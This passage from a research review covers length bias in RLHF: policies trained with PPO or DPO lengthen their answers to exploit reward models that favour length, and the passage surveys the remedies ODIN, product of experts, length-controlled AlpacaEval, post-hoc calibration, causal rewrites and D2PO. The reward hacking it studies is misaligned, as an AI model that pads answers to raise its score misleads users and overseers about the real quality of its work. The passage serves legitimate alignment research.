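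The table also shows that the correlation poorly predicts how long a policy's answers will be. On RLCD, augmentation reduced the correlation the most and produced the longest answers. On WebGPT, truncation left the correlation almost unchanged, yet answers after PPO were 89 tokens shorter than with the standard reward model. The size of the scores affects PPO, which weighs the extra reward from a longer answer against the KL penalty, but it doesn't affect the correlation. The policy also moves towards text unlike the samples used to measure the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this second point, that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction to a reward model will work once a policy optimizes against it.

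The revised paper identifies reward models as the main source of the length bias. The Stack results strongly support this, since only a change to the data made answers shorter than the SFT model's. The other datasets don't strongly support it, because the successful changes to PPO shortened answers more than the changes to the data did on WebGPT, and the length penalty produced the shortest answers on RLCD.

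### DPO, larger reward models and harmlessness

In smaller checks in the paper's appendix, DPO also lengthened answers, so PPO is not necessary for the increase. This suggests that the cause lies in the preference data and the way models learn from it. On RLCD, however, DPO added only 9 tokens, compared with 35 for PPO. DPO's implicit reward predicted preferences with 57% accuracy on WebGPT, 62% on Stack and 78% on RLCD, no better than the separate reward models.

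The 13-billion-parameter reward model was 81.2% accurate on RLCD, compared with 80% for the smaller one. This check measured only accuracy, not correlation with length, so it doesn't show whether the larger models relied less on length.

PPO did not lengthen answers when it used the harmlessness reward model, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. This model was only 68% accurate, so it also had trouble learning from its preference pairs. A reward model that has trouble learning preferences therefore doesn't always score longer answers higher.

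## Reception and later work on length bias

Later papers on length bias cite *A Long Way to Go* mostly as evidence that RLHF makes answers longer, and sometimes for the finding that PPO did about as well with a length-only reward as with a learned reward model. They often leave out the limits Singhal and colleagues placed on those results. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write that a reward based only on length can reproduce most of the improvement from existing reward models, but the original experiment covered only three helpfulness datasets and seven-billion-parameter models.

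*ODIN* cites the paper for the claim that answers look more detailed after RLHF while their quality does not improve. This claim goes further than the original results, in which the judges preferred the longer answers and about half of the reward gain on Stack remained at fixed length. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) make a similar overstatement in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, citing the length study as a case where "models only learn to increase response length".

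Bu and colleagues came closest to a replication. They repeated the WebGPT experiment and the balancing remedy with a different base model, and answers again grew longer. But in preliminary experiments with other models and datasets, they found that PPO did not always exploit length. They suspect that the problem depends on particular combinations of data, training method and model.

*ODIN* also contains a direct criticism of the length penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried. Their penalty grew with length at a rate of σ/N per token, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and N is a base length. To remove the correlation between reward and length, the rate would have to be:

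a = Cov(R, len) / Var(len) = ρ · σ / σ_len

Here ρ is the correlation and σ_len is the standard deviation of answer lengths. If ρ is 0.72 and N is 100 tokens, the two rates agree only when σ_len is 72 tokens. If σ_len is 36, the penalty is half as large as it should be. The right rate also changes during training as the policy's answers change. The *ODIN* team used an adjustable constant instead, which improved the trade-off between quality and length. The criticism is sound, but it may not explain why the original penalty runs failed, because Singhal and colleagues saw similar failures with several forms of the penalty.

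### Early remedies

Another paper from October 2023 reported the same bias independently and concentrated on removing it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs, a technique called product of experts. The main model had seven billion parameters. The other had 560 million, and the team added random noise to its input, which obscured the meaning of an answer but not its length. The small model could therefore account for whatever length predicted, leaving the main model less reason to learn it. PPO then used only the main model. (Bu and colleagues mistakenly credit this method to Singhal's team.)

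With a policy based on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the method produced answers about 15% shorter than ordinary PPO's. Human annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. With a policy based on BLOOMZ, ordinary PPO had lengthened answers by only 2%, so the method had little to correct.

*ODIN* (2024) uses one reward model with two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the full reward. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score not to. PPO then uses only the quality head. The resulting policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length, even though the team had put more effort into tuning the latter.

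Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the judge instead of the reward model. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The team fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term]

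The model term captures overall quality, the instruction term captures how hard each instruction is, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. This adjustment raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that some owed their ranking partly to longer answers.

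The length-controlled win rate treats any effect of length as unwanted, so a model may lose credit for the additional useful information in its longer answers. Several later studies still use it as a main measure of success.

### Newer corrections to reward models

Huang and colleagues correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they take a large set of scored answers and fit a smooth curve, r̂, of average reward against length. The corrected gap between two answers is:

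[R(y₁) − R(y₂)] − [r̂(len y₁) − r̂(len y₂)]

Like NRG, the method compares each answer with others of similar length. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.5, while the average scores at those lengths are 1.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.6 for the longer answer and 0.9 for the shorter one, so the shorter answer wins by 0.3. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

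It also shares NRG's weakness of treating any real quality that tends to come with length as part of the bias. For such cases, Huang and colleagues add a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract.

The correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, using corrected scores to choose the training pairs for DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

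A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character did almost as well, with a win rate of 50.0%. Across four combinations of language model and reward model, it achieved between 42% and 85% of the full method's gain. It may have worked better than the penalty in Singhal's experiments because it only changed which answers went into the DPO pairs and could not stall a PPO run.

Bu and colleagues object to removing the length effect equally for every question, since some questions deserve long answers. Their adaptive method keeps separate heads for quality and length, as *ODIN* does, but adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

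R(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length(x, y)

The weight w(x) determines how much the length score counts for that prompt. On WebGPT, this reward model predicted preferences with 63.2% accuracy, one point better than the ordinary reward model and five points better than *ODIN*. The policy trained with it wrote responses averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for ordinary PPO. It won 37% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28%, while the *ODIN* policy won 28% and lost 31%.

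This supports the objection, although the evidence that the model learned which questions need long answers is indirect. The team classed a prompt as length-sensitive if raters had preferred the longer of its two answers, but the raters may have preferred it for reasons other than length.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) directly tested whether a reward model favours length or the content that comes with it, which none of these methods does. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers. Some rewrites kept an answer's meaning and changed its length, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others kept the length and changed the content, for instance by removing details.

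The team used GPT-4o-mini to shorten the longer answer in each pair to the length of the other answer without changing its meaning. If a reward model preferred the long answer originally but not after it was shortened, the original preference probably depended on length. The team called a pair biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the model's choice, and 47% of pairs were biased by this definition. The rate for preference data in general is probably lower, because the sample contained only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

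They then trained reward models on about 412,000 new pairs. Some pairs favoured B over the shortened A, and others favoured an original answer over an equally long version with worse content. A three-billion-parameter policy trained against one of these reward models had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its answers were 45% shorter, and its unadjusted win rate was also higher. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a policy trained with the team's version of *ODIN* wrote answers of similar length but had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%.

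The new reward model stopped favouring length but showed little ability to pick the better answer, which makes it hard to explain what it learned or why the policy improved so much. On the first version of RewardBench, it was right 50.6% of the time, about as often as guessing. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. The labels on the shortened pairs are also weaker evidence than human judgments, because they were made by reversing a reward model's choices.

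In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as *ODIN* require developers to name the unwanted feature in advance. Their reward model divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. An additional head is trained to predict preferences from the other part, while training also removes from that part any information that helps the prediction. This is meant to leave features such as length or flattery in the unused part without developers having to list them.

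Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that collecting more preferences of the same kind won't remove a spurious correlation, because the correlation is a property of the data's distribution. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a feature such as length, and label each answer as the winner half the time. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the rewards the model gives the two answers, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores both equally. Choosing the ties with the largest reward differences reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random selection did.

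When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, they penalize length mainly to save computation rather than to discourage padding. On a mathematics problem, a program can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so padding cannot raise the reward, though longer reasoning may help the model find the answer. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, and a model solves a problem 30% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 50% of the time with 4,000. The average reward is 0.2 for the short attempts and 0.1 for the long ones, so training favours the less accurate approach. But developers can measure the lost accuracy and reduce the penalty, which is much harder when the reward comes from human preferences.

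### Singhal's later work

Singhal's later papers address wider problems in learning from preferences. One is that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's text changes. In *D2PO* (discriminator-guided DPO), Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) therefore keep updating the reward model, which serves as the discriminator.

Both models start with training on the same 1,600 preference pairs. The method then repeats these steps:

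1. The policy writes two answers to each of a series of prompts.
2. The reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on these cheap "silver" labels with DPO.
3. At intervals, the method selects recent pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, where the reward model is least certain, and obtains reliable "gold" labels for them from a person or another trusted source.
4. The reward model trains on the gold labels, and the policy can train on them too.

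In D2PO, a small number of expensive gold labels keeps the reward model up to date, and the reward model provides many more labels for training the policy. Singhal's team compared this with training the policy on gold labels alone. In one task, Word Collector, the policy had to write 50 words that included as many as possible of 30 common words. D2PO needed 100 new gold labels to reach a reward that took 300 when training on gold labels alone. Including the initial 1,600 pairs, the totals are 1,700 and 1,900, a much smaller saving.

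In the D2PO experiments, a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 preferences became less accurate on most tasks as the policy changed, and at times did no better than guessing. D2PO's reward model, which was updated during training, stayed more accurate with far less data. Using the policy as its own judge was less reliable, and training this way failed on two of the four artificial tasks.

D2PO's benefits were less clear on arithmetic, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Word Collector fixes output length, so its result doesn't show whether D2PO would prevent answers from growing longer.

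Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI studied spurious correlations by planting them in training data. In some datasets, correct answers contained an irrelevant date or a particular word. Others covered a narrow range of cases, such as math problems with answers only between 1 and 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The team trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets at both levels. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from answers individually labeled as good or bad. This produced 162 trained models.

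The table gives the average accuracy across the three model sizes for some of the datasets, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: particular words in correct answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a document: dates in correct answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
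| Questions about a document: correct answer always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO did better on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents. The planted words and dates did little harm, even at 90%. Training on documents where the recorded answer was almost always "no answer" gave the worst result, and it affected supervised fine-tuning most.

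Shuieh and colleagues describe the preference methods as relatively robust in mathematics, but those methods may just have changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO ran for one epoch. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and without their original accuracy for comparison, it is hard to tell robustness from a lack of learning. The tests also measured only whether answers were correct, and a model could have learned to insert needless dates, much as a policy learns to pad its answers, without losing accuracy.

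Singhal is the second author of *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, which deals with something that ordinary preference labels leave out: how much better the preferred answer is. People are inconsistent when they express this as a number, so Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the reward gap between A and B should be larger. Their version of DPO uses the loss:

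−log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

Here σ is the logistic function, and each m is the gap in DPO's implicit reward between the preferred and dispreferred answers. The method treats m_weak as a fixed target and limits its size. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference instead of strengthening the stronger one.

The team compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model's implicit reward predicted held-out preferences with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO. Random pairing gave no such improvement in accuracy but produced better answers. A larger reward model scored them above ordinary DPO's answers 62% of the time, compared with 58% for equal representation. Random pairing probably produced better answers because it gives more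 weight to strong preferences, while equal representation makes the model fit many weak and possibly noisy ones.

The gain from random pairing does not appear to come mainly from length. On AlpacaEval, the new method's answers were less than 3% longer than ordinary DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 14.2%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary DPO. When GPT-4.1-mini judged strength for a smaller dataset, the larger reward model again scored the new method's answers higher 62% of the time. Those answers were about 9% longer than ordinary DPO's, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 7.7% to 11.1%.
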